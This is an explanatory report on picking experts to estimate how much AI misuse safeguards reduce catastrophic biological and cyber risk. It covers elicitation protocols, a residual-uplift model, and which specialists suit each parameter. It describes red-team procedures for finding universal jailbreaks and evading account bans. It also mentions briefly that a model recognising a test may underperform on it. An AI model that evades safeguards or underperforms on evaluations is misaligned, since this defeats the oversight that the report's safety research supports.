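# Choosing experts to estimate how well AI safeguards work: subject coverage and conflicts of interest

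## What experts are asked to estimate about an AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure that makes an AI system harder to misuse. Companies that offer AI assistants to the public often use several together. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the user's messages and the answers the model is about to give, and block whatever looks harmful. Identity checks strengthen account bans by making it difficult to open a new account under another name.

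The heaviest of these measures are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a person with little training using an assistant to help make a biological weapon or sabotage a power grid. Recent laws in California and New York count a risk as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Anyone deciding whether to release a model with safeguards would like to know how much of that risk the safeguards remove, but no instrument measures it. Analysts therefore split the risk into smaller quantities, such as the number of people who attempt an attack in a year. They ask experts to estimate each quantity, so the results depend heavily on which experts they choose.

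### Why tests and past incidents do not supply the number

Developers usually test a safeguard by red-teaming, which means having people try to defeat it and recording the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers of the kind just described, uses a typical procedure. Red-teamers received access to the protected model and eight questions it was supposed to refuse. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting technique that gets the model to answer all the questions. The testers counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as the same model's answer without safeguards, and they classed any attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability. Red-teamers also reported how long each attack took to develop.

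So the test yields a share of questions answered and a number of hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has such figures for successive models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that, for certain kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

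A safeguard that takes several hours to jailbreak may well stop someone who would give up after an afternoon, but it would barely delay someone prepared to spend a year on an attack. The test doesn't measure how many people of either sort exist, or how likely they are to succeed at the steps after the jailbreak. A test that finds no flaws doesn't prove much either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources, and the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds they have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, traces the general problem to the purpose of evaluations. Researchers design them to be reproducible and comparable, under simplified conditions, whereas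 a risk model needs inputs about adversaries who adapt and attacks that take many steps.

Past incidents help even less. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Cybercrime is common (the FBI logged 859,532 complaints in 2024), but Jackson and colleagues point out that the public databases that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part in an attack. They also expect that attacks made without AI, the natural point of comparison, will become harder to identify as attackers build AI into their ordinary work. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine predictions about how the first such event may happen and treats it as still to come. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no comparable records for checking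 a model of catastrophic AI misuse.

Analysts who need a figure sometimes supply it themselves. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected cyber harm by a factor for the conditions of release, which they set at 1 for ordinary public access and lower where the company vets its users. They call these factors "uncited author priors". Their conclusion that vetted access might keep expected harm below a billion dollars a year rests partly on these guesses.

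### Expert elicitation and the IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges of uncertainty, from people who know the subject. It is common in nuclear safety. Each estimate fills in one parameter of a risk model, such as the number of attempts per year or the probability that an attempt succeeds, with either a single number or a distribution. The parameters follow a causal chain from a person's intention to cause harm, through the AI's assistance and the execution of the attack, to the damage done.

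*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from a chain of events leading to harm by multiplying three quantities: how often someone starts the chain, the probability that it runs to the end, and the harm if it does. The paper estimates this product with and without AI assistance. The difference is uplift, the increase in risk caused by access to an AI system. (Researchers also use "uplift" for an increase in one person's success at a task.) Residual uplift is the uplift that remains once safeguards are in place.

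Murray and colleagues elicit expert estimates using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain how to run it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and suggest a varied panel of about 10 to 20 people.

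Each expert begins alone. Panel members may consult any source and anyone they like except one another, and each then answers a question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking about the extremes first makes experts consider the evidence for unusual values before a best guess can act as an anchor. Their confidence should fall between 50% and 100%, because a figure below 50% means they think the truth is more likely to lie outside their range than inside it, which is rarely what people mean. When the quantity is the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the last part so that experts don't have to state their confidence in a probability.

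Since experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not comparable as they stand. The analyst stretches or shrinks each one to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. With best guess $B$, lowest value $L$, highest value $U$, stated confidence $C$ and common level $S$, the new limits are

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

Suppose an expert guesses that getting round a safeguard takes 30 hours, with a range of 10 to 100 hours and 60% confidence. Converted to 80% confidence, the range becomes roughly 3 to 123 hours. Experts state their own confidence level because earlier experiments found that they are less overconfident when they have to do so.

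The panel then sees everyone's answers on a graph, under code names, and discusses them. A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and catch questions that experts have read differently, and nobody pushes for agreement. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately.

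In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a single reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put it at 0.5 or less, and the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. The discussion helped, but the first round shows how badly a single stray answer can distort a plain average in a small group. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge large comparisons in which averaging experts' ranges did worse than combining distributions fitted to those ranges, but they keep the average because it is quick and participants understand it.

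Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller test in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, in which 76 participants in eight groups answered 14 questions about the reef. Pooled judgements were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round improved on the first. Monitoring data eventually settled all 14 questions, but nobody will find out the true probability that a novice succeeds in a biological attack. The protocol's designers also say clearly that a structured process does not guarantee accuracy.

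AI researchers first used the protocol to interpret capability tests. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group with that model would develop and deploy malware. The later *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models whole attacks in nine scenarios, using estimates with ranges from cybersecurity experts and from AI models that stand in for experts. It assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, as if any safeguards had already failed, so it estimates uplift but not how much a working safeguard would reduce it.

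### A model of what the safeguard takes away

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and this one is built around a small mathematical model. The attackers in the model are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and the safeguard works by wasting their time. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route.

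The model needs seven inputs. Most come from people who work out how an attack would proceed, whom Clymer and colleagues call threat model experts.

| Symbol | Quantity | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected attempts per year | Experts |
| $D$ | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| $T$, with density $f_T(t)$ | Time that a person invests in an attempt | Experts |
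| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Probability of success after time $t$ with no assistant available | Experts |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | The same probability with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| $Q$ | Harmful requests per unit of time to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| $E(r)$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered | Red-team test |

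The last of these is the evasion cost. Risk without any assistant is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average probability of success, where the average runs over the different lengths of time that people are willing to invest:

$$R(A_{\text{none}})=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

(The paper prints the unprotected assistant's curve inside this integral, evidently a slip.) Risk with the protected assistant has the same form, with a new success curve:

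$$R(A_{\text{post}})=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The uplift that survives the safeguards is the difference between the two:

$$U(A_{\text{post}})=R(A_{\text{post}})-R(A_{\text{none}})$$

That leaves the curve $p_{\text{post}}$, which no one estimates directly. A novice with an unprotected assistant needs time $r/Q$ to make $r$ requests. With safeguards in the way, the same $r$ answers take $r/Q$ plus the evasion time, and they bring the novice to the same point:

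$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In other words, the safeguard slides each point of the success curve to a later date.

In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and a successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average. Five give up after 40 days and five after 100. Without an AI assistant, each person in the first group has a 0.1% chance of success and each person in the second has a 0.5% chance. With an assistant that has no safeguard, those chances rise to 1% and 5%. Expected deaths therefore rise from 30 a year to 300.

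Now the company adds safeguards. The novice would otherwise make two requests a day, but evading the safeguards takes an extra three quarters of a day per request. The 80 requests that took 40 days now take 100. The more patient novices complete them all and reach the same 1% chance that a user facing no safeguards has at day 40. The others get only as far as that user gets in 16 days, when the chance is, say, 0.2%. Expected deaths come to 60 a year, and the residual uplift is 30, down from 270.

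The red team contributed one number to that calculation, the three quarters of a day. If the patient half would persist for 250 days, they would reach the 5% chance, and the risk with safeguards in place would rise from 60 to 260 deaths a year. (The risk with no assistant would rise too, by an amount that depends on $p_{\text{none}}$.) The test results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an expert's opinion about how long the patient half would persist.

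Even the estimate of how much effort it takes to evade a safeguard relies partly on judgement. Clymer and colleagues have the developer test account bans separately and include the time they add, using expert judgement for tricks that a red team cannot legally try. Someone must then extend the curve beyond the period of the test. The effort required can also fall sharply after release if a universal jailbreak spreads. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months after that to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer who can react within a month would have time to restrict access.

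Clymer and colleagues write that the model rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false", but they think all six can be made to err on the side of caution. The assumption of a fixed number of attempts per year is especially doubtful. The same $a$ appears in both risk formulas, so the model leaves out any attempts by people who would not have tried without the assistant. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, ask their experts to consider whether AI draws in less skilled attackers. If AI doubled the number of attempts in the example, the residual uplift would be 90 deaths a year instead of 30. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally more useful than having no model.

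### The people who might know

Four kinds of expert could plausibly fill in the table. Subject specialists work in the field where the harm would occur, such as virology, biosecurity or offensive cybersecurity. Red teamers try to defeat safeguards for money or other rewards, and know from practice what it takes to evade them. Safeguard engineers design, build or operate the safeguards, usually as employees of the AI company. Generalist forecasters are chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts rather than for knowledge of any one subject; the best are called superforecasters.

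In their reef study, Hemming and colleagues distinguish between knowing a subject, applying that knowledge to unfamiliar circumstances, and expressing it accurately in probabilities. A distinguished virologist may have only the first of these skills, which is the case for including forecasters.

For every row of the table, an analyst has to ask who knows the number and who has a stake in it. Clymer and colleagues say that red team members should hold no equity in the developer, because a shareholder gains when the model goes on sale and so has a reason to attack it half-heartedly. For the experts who estimate $a$, $D$ and $T$, their safety case lists only "expert assessment" as evidence and sets no such condition. Yet a low guess for any of the three lowers the estimated risk, just as a half-hearted attack by the red team would.

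## Which knowledge each parameter needs

An expert with no stake in a safeguard is still of little use without work experience relevant to the parameter being estimated. The inputs to a misuse model range from how many people attempt an attack to how fast an engineer can close a loophole, and hardly any career covers more than two or three of them. An analyst can't infer which ones from an expert's seniority. Psychologists who study expert judgement look instead at what the person has had the chance to learn from.

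### A test for fit

Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which professional intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuition was impressive. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the same signs to precede the same outcomes, and when the person has had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A nurse in a neonatal ward meets both conditions, because she soon learns whether an infant she suspects of having an infection has one. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

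Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of the difference in experts' performance to the task rather than the person. In his lists of occupations, which Kahneman and Klein reproduce, livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots and insurance analysts perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

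For someone choosing a panel, this comes down to one question: has this person had repeated, prompt feedback on this quantity?

It matters most that an expert is skilled at estimating the specific quantity in question. Auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, of experts who perform well and experts who perform poorly, because they are good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. It also makes people overconfident, because success at one task makes them trust their judgment on a neighbouring task where they have no skill. Asking experts how confident they are won't reveal the problem, since people feel much the same about a sound intuition and a faulty one.

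The test fits elicitation panels imperfectly, because Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgements made without deliberate analysis, and panel members have time to look things up. Where good data exist, a careful researcher with no track record can do well. For some inputs nobody passes the test, so the analyst has to rely on whoever knows the closest comparable cases and accept wide ranges.

### Attempts and persistence

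*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows that the quality of evidence can vary within a single input. It models one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus to start an epidemic, and rates the evidence for each parameter. It gives a high rating to the evidence on how many people have a relevant education and enough money, because governments publish degree counts and household wealth. Estimating this number therefore doesn't require a terrorism expert. The paper's estimate is about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others.

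The rate at which such people set out to cause an epidemic gets a low rating. Righetti's figures range from about three in ten million a year among the biologists to one in a hundred million among people without a science degree. In his scenario with AI assistance, he doubles the rate for everyone except the biologists. An analyst who holds attempts constant would miss this increase. Experts disagree about these rates, and he notes that national security agencies may have private data. The people to ask are therefore terrorism researchers and threat-intelligence analysts, preferably those with access to such data.

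Shanteau's list is discouraging about intelligence analysts, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall et al., 2026) includes intelligence analysis among the fields where important tasks may well meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Goldfarb, Hall and their colleagues work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations out of expert judgement, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Both views can be right, because analysts do different tasks. Kahneman observes that they may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An analyst who follows a ransomware gang from month to month finds out whether last month's expectations were right, but one who estimates how many people a year try to build a biological weapon doesn't find out whether the estimate was accurate.

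Cyber analysts also have more data to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues find observed frequencies for attack volume, success and harm in cybersecurity, but for none of the three in sophisticated biological attacks.

Persistence, meaning how long a person keeps trying, poses a similar problem. In the case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes that Righetti collected, 46–58% of plotters kept going for at least three months and 5–45% for a year. Biosecurity specialists and superforecasters he surveyed gave lower figures, about 35% and 5%. As a sanity check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. His rule of thumb is that about half of those still trying drop out each time the duration doubles. Of the people who put in one month, the share still trying after $t$ months is then roughly $1/t$, or 32% at three months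 and 8% at a year. His 90% range for the one-year figure is 2% to 30%.

The estimated effect of a delay depends on which evidence is used. Suppose a safeguard turns three months of work into six. In the survey, the share of people who persist falls from 35% at three months to 15% at six, so more than half of those who would have lasted three months give up before finishing. In the case studies, the share at six months is 37–64%, hardly lower than at three months, so the same delay might stop almost nobody.

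The case studies probably overstate persistence, because a plot that someone drops after two weeks seldom leaves a trace. A terrorism researcher is more likely than a biologist to know what the case studies are missing. That is a good reason to ask one about persistence, even though nobody has had prompt feedback on estimates of it.

### Success without AI

When the parameter is a novice's chance of success without AI, biologists who train beginners come closest to passing the test. They learn within days or weeks which procedures beginners get to work. Righetti estimates that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could synthesise a virus, compared with about 1% of those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and about 0.1% of everyone else. He also reports that published sources disagree about how hard the work is.

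Biologists have watched beginners who had a supervisor, a proper laboratory and no reason to hide, so Righetti estimates laboratory success separately from operational success, which includes getting materials and avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues divide the process further, into six stages, and note the main barrier at each. Laboratory biologists are the right experts when the barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up at the bench and cannot easily write down. Police investigators and biodefence specialists have seen more of the relevant failures when the barrier is physical or consists of screening and surveillance.

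All of these people have had feedback on single steps only, never on the whole sequence.

In cybersecurity, the natural choice is a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. Penetration testers do this many times a year and learn the result quickly. Researchers also build cyber ranges, practice networks for measuring how far an attacker gets. Anterola and colleagues describe one with 32 steps that imitates a corporate network.

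Penetration testers are skilled professionals, so they may misjudge how often someone with little experience gets stuck. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Shanteau found that experts do better when what they judge doesn't change, but Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month. Someone who left the work three years ago may have had excellent feedback, but on practices that have since changed.

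### Success with an unprotected model

The next input is the novice's probability of success with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. Estimating it requires knowledge of both the attack and the AI. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe said that people with both kinds of knowledge are even rarer than subject specialists, and thought that only people with both could give meaningful estimates. An analyst who can't find them can pair a subject specialist with an AI evaluator, who runs and interprets tests of what models can do.

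Anterola and colleagues report results that show what a biologist and an evaluator each add. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with biological protocols, the measured uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. If a biologist concluded that Opus 4.6 was safer, an evaluator would object that the samples were small, that there were no confidence intervals, and that a model able to recognise a test may underperform on it.

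Evaluators also have blind spots, and might read too much into a test result. Leading models scored about 52% on a test of virology troubleshooting, against about 22% for human experts, but a biologist would point out that the test covers tacit knowledge at one stage, in written form. Anterola and colleagues found no established test for the delivery stage. An attacker has to get through every stage, so even a large improvement at one does little for the overall chance of success while another remains very hard.

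Specialists may also have different kinds of AI in mind. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares two reports on biological misuse, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. The National Academies concentrated on biological design tools, such as systems for engineering proteins, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen autonomously. RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. The two reports can imply quite different policies. If panel members haven't agreed on which system they are assessing, their estimates could split in a similar way, and the analyst might mistake this for a disagreement about risk.

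Evaluators can also estimate how often a novice makes useful requests, because they watch people work with a model during uplift trials, which virologists normally do not do.

### Evasion cost, and why builders should not test their own work

Red teamers pass the test most clearly, because each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds or fails within minutes and they make many attempts. Their estimates should still start from measured results, such as logged hours, because people remember interesting cases more readily. Red teamers also know how long the work takes them, which may differ from how long it takes a novice. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by hiring contractors for their technical skill, reasoning that if the contractors need 30 hours, a typical novice will need at least as long.

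The people who build a safeguard can get quick results by testing it themselves, but those results can mislead. A builder designs defences against the misuses they have in mind, and if they also design the test, it will cover the same misuses. If they overlooked a method, neither the defence nor the test will cover it, so the safeguard can pass the test and still be vulnerable to that method.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) advises separating the red team from the development of safeguards, to reduce "the risk of shared blind spots". Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which an early twentieth-century physician was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease.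 Builders who test their own work face a much milder version of this problem, since their earlier choices help produce the result that reassures them.

The advice is about who does the testing, and it doesn't require keeping the testers in the dark. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards' settings, to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might invest. They would accept either a separate expert team inside the company or outside partners, because both bring a different set of assumptions. (Whether employees have other reasons to go easy on a safeguard is a question about interests, and separating the teams does not answer it.)

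Clymer and colleagues guard against the opposite problem, in which builders learn the habits of one particular red team. Apart from routine patching, the developer they describe doesn't train the safeguards on what the red team tried, because the safeguards might then do well against those testers and badly against everyone else.

### Bans, identity checks and patching

In the main test of the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the system tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, but they keep their accounts. The amount of time to add depends on how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks, which has little to do with jailbreaking skill. A second team measures this time, though Clymer and colleagues note that existing studies may already contain the figure and that the developer has to measure it only once for a given set of checks.

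Fraud and abuse specialists at banks and large online platforms know the most about banned users who return, because they deal with people coming back under false names every day. But they only sometimes learn about the accounts they miss. Shanteau's auditors, who do poorly with signs of fraud, may have a similar gap in their feedback. When a specialist says that few banned users return, the analyst should ask how the specialist would know about those who weren't caught.

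Safeguard engineers are the right people to ask about patching speed and the upkeep of the whole system. They have records of when a report came in and when the fix went live. The example safety case assumes that the developer updates its models every 24 hours and corrects a dangerous deployment within a month, and an engineer on the team can say whether these assumptions are realistic. It is harder to judge whether a fix will last, because a loophole that nobody reports again may be closed or may still be open.

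The protection that patching gives also depends on how many useful answers a novice can collect before the loophole closes. Clymer and colleagues rely on an expert assessment that novices gain nothing from more than three answered requests a day. Although this number is used in an engineering test, a subject specialist should supply it because it concerns how fast work on an attack proceeds.

### Switching to other models

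Clymer and colleagues have no separate input for novices who are refused and then try another source, such as a rival's assistant or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If the alternative is nearly as good, the safeguard prevents fewer attacks than an estimate that leaves out this option would suggest.

Analysts who compare AI models across companies can estimate how far the best alternative lags behind and check their estimates against each new release. They know much less about what people do after a refusal. Anterola and colleagues let their guessed multiplier for release conditions exceed 1 when a model's weights are open, because people can copy and modify it freely.

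### Damage

Estimating the harm from a biological attack requires both epidemiologists and virologists. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people would die once an epidemic is under way. Righetti puts that toll at about 2.5 million for an engineered epidemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and gives the evidence a high rating because there is a large literature on natural pandemics. He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about 20%, but gives the evidence for that a low rating. Estimating that chance also requires virologists, because it depends on both the properties of the virus and how diseases spread.

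For cyberattacks, loss modellers are a better choice than security engineers. Insurance analysts are on Shanteau's list of good performers, and they see claims and know what a total includes. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the worldwide cost of cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The larger figure is global, counts spending on defence, and leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. A penetration tester who remembers only one of these totals could be off by a factor of 30 before even considering AI. However, even loss modellers have had feedback mainly on ordinary incidents, and a catastrophe may not resemble many small claims.

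### The matches in one table

| Quantity | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Repeated, prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Terrorism researchers; threat analysts with access to intelligence files | Threat-intelligence analysts who follow criminal groups | Bio: no. Cyber: on known groups |
| Persistence | Terrorism researchers who study failed and abandoned plots | Threat-intelligence analysts; staff who respond to break-ins | Bio: very little. Cyber: some |
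| Success without AI | Biologists who train beginners; police and biodefence specialists for procurement and secrecy | Penetration testers | Bio: on single steps. Cyber: yes |
| Success with an unprotected model | Laboratory biologists paired with AI evaluators | Penetration testers paired with AI evaluators | Some, from uplift trials and cyber ranges |
| Evasion cost | Red teamers with measured results | Red teamers with measured results | Yes |
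| Bans and identity checks | Fraud and abuse specialists | Fraud and abuse specialists | On the accounts they catch |
| Patching speed and upkeep | Safeguard engineers | Safeguard engineers | On speed, less on whether a fix lasts |
| Switching to other models | Analysts who compare AI models | Analysts who compare AI models | On what models can do, not on what users choose |
| Damage | Epidemiologists, with virologists on whether an outbreak spreads | Loss modellers and insurance analysts | Bio: natural outbreaks. Cyber: ordinary incidents |

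Researchers have so far tended to put every question to the same people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports estimates of every factor from the same nine cybersecurity experts, whom it describes as a convenience sample. Its model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons.

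Murray and colleagues defend using the same experts for every parameter, arguing that estimating some parameters helps people estimate others in the same model. This argument has some merit, since a figure for persistence and a figure for success after three months fit together only if the experts who gave them mean the same thing by an attempt. But the experts also have to answer questions outside their experience, and a good penetration tester answering 50 questions will get some about the size of ransoms. Using one group looks more defensible in cybersecurity, where one career can cover several rows of the table, than in biology, where a virologist and a terrorism researcher may never have met.

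### A virologist on persistence, a red teamer on the laboratory

A virologist's experience with doctoral students doesn't show how long an isolated novice with violent aims would keep trying to make a dangerous virus before giving up or turning to something easier. The question may feel familiar to a virologist who has watched dozens of students persist through failed experiments, but those students had passed a selection process and had a salary, colleagues and a degree to look forward to. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which Righetti mentions, failed several times to make biological agents and switched to sarin, a nerve gas. How long it persisted with biology depended partly on the alternatives, which terrorism researchers know more about than virologists do.

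The virologist knows half of the answer, which is how long the work takes and how often it goes wrong. So it makes sense to ask the virologist how many failures a beginner should expect before succeeding, and the terrorism researcher how many people would carry on after that many failures.

Red teamers face a similar difficulty when asked whether a partial answer would help someone in a laboratory. In the example safety case, they see a score for each answer they submit, from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as the unprotected model. They soon become good at predicting the score, but they never see anyone try to use the answer. A response that scores 0.5 might save a novice weeks of reading, or it might omit the one detail that makes the procedure work. After years of feedback on scores, a red teamer can feel quite sure how useful an answer would be in a laboratory, despite having had no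 feedback on that question.

A laboratory biologist can judge which omissions matter, and should do so when writing the requests and marking scheme, before the test begins. Clymer and colleagues have threat model experts design the requests for much the same reason. If the marking scheme is poor, the red team's hours will measure the effort needed to get answers of unknown value.

### What a wrong number of attempts does

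A small example shows how much a mismatch can cost. All its numbers are invented. Ten people a year attempt an attack. Each has a 0.5% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with an unprotected model. Let $s$ be the share of the added success that the safeguard removes, a single number in place of the curves that Clymer and colleagues use, and suppose $s=0.8$. The chance of success with the protected model is then

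$$0.5\%+(1-0.8)\times(2\%-0.5\%)=0.8\%.$$

With $a$ attempts a year, the safeguard removes

$$a\,s\,(p_{\text{pre}}-p_{\text{none}})=10\times0.8\times0.015=0.12$$

expected successes a year, and the residual uplift is

$$a\,(1-s)\,(p_{\text{pre}}-p_{\text{none}})=10\times0.2\times0.015=0.03.$$

That is about one extra successful attack every 33 years. Suppose the estimate of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

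| True attempts per year | Successes removed per year | Residual uplift per year | One extra success every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 333 years |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 33 years |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.3 years |

A tenfold error in the number of attempts, $a$, changes both figures tenfold, because $a$ multiplies each of them. Errors of this size are plausible. The specialists and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model estimated the current annual chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. That range reflects doubt about several parameters, not just the number of attempts.

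Better knowledge of the safeguard cannot correct the error. Suppose the engineers know only that $s$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With ten attempts a year, the residual uplift is between 0.015 and 0.045. If further tests establish that $s$ is exactly 0.8, this threefold range disappears. But if the number of attempts could be anything from 1 to 100, the residual uplift could still be anywhere between 0.003 and 0.3, a hundredfold range, because testing a safeguard doesn't measure how many people want to attack. If the true number of attempts is 100, the company would need a safeguard with $s=0.98$ to reduce the residual uplift to the level it thought it had.

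Precision about $s$ matters more when a safeguard is very strong. Moving from 0.98 to 0.998 cuts the residual uplift tenfold, as much as a tenfold drop in attempts would. Yet even $s$ is not purely a fact about the safeguard. It depends on how many novices outlast the delay, so an engineer who offers a value for it has also made an assumption about persistence. (A biased value of $s$ is a separate danger.)

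An analyst who wants to know which of two safeguards removes more risk doesn't need the number of attempts, $a$, because it multiplies both results equally. Red teamers, engineers and subject specialists can settle that comparison between them. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about whole risk models, which may differ widely on expected damage and still rank the same measures in the same order. A company that has to show that its risk is below a fixed limit must estimate $a$, so it needs the terrorism researchers, however wide their ranges are.

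## When subject specialists or generalist forecasters are more accurate

People who know the relevant field can still be bad at turning that knowledge into numerical estimates. In 2025, a group of virologists predicted what percentage of beginners would complete a set of laboratory tasks using only the internet for guidance. Their median prediction was 30%, but the actual figure was about 7%. Superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record, had a median prediction of 8%.

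### Knowing a subject and judging a probability

Forecasters' skill is calibration, which means that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Over many questions, about 80% of a well-calibrated person's 80% ranges contain the true value, and about one in ten of the events they consider 10% likely happen. A person can be well calibrated with little knowledge. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. A meteorologist who has studied today's clouds may give a much more useful forecast, or may be far too sure of it.

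Analysts can check calibration only on questions whose outcomes become known, so they have to assume that a good record on ordinary questions, often about geopolitics, carries over to rare attacks. Larrick and Feiler give some reason to doubt this, reporting that superior performance in one field transfers very little to others. Forecasters who answer questions about virology are often working far outside the field in which they earned their record.

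Reputation doesn't reliably identify specialists who also estimate well. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people working in medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health. After briefly describing their careers to one another, participants privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. Each workshop had five to ten questions about facts in the participants' own field that the organisers could check, for instance against unpublished experimental results.

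Participants largely agreed on who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, although in some workshops most participants were strangers to each other. These ratings of status followed years of experience fairly closely but hardly predicted accuracy. The six correlations between status and error in the final answers ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops (a negative correlation means that high-status people were closer to the truth), and none was statistically significant.

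Better-regarded experts may still be slightly more accurate. Five of the six correlations point that way, one only barely, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to reveal a modest relationship. But the average of everyone's answers after a discussion was usually at least as good as the most respected person's answers. Burgman and colleagues conclude that an organiser can find the accurate people only by testing them. Some methods then give more weight to those who score well.

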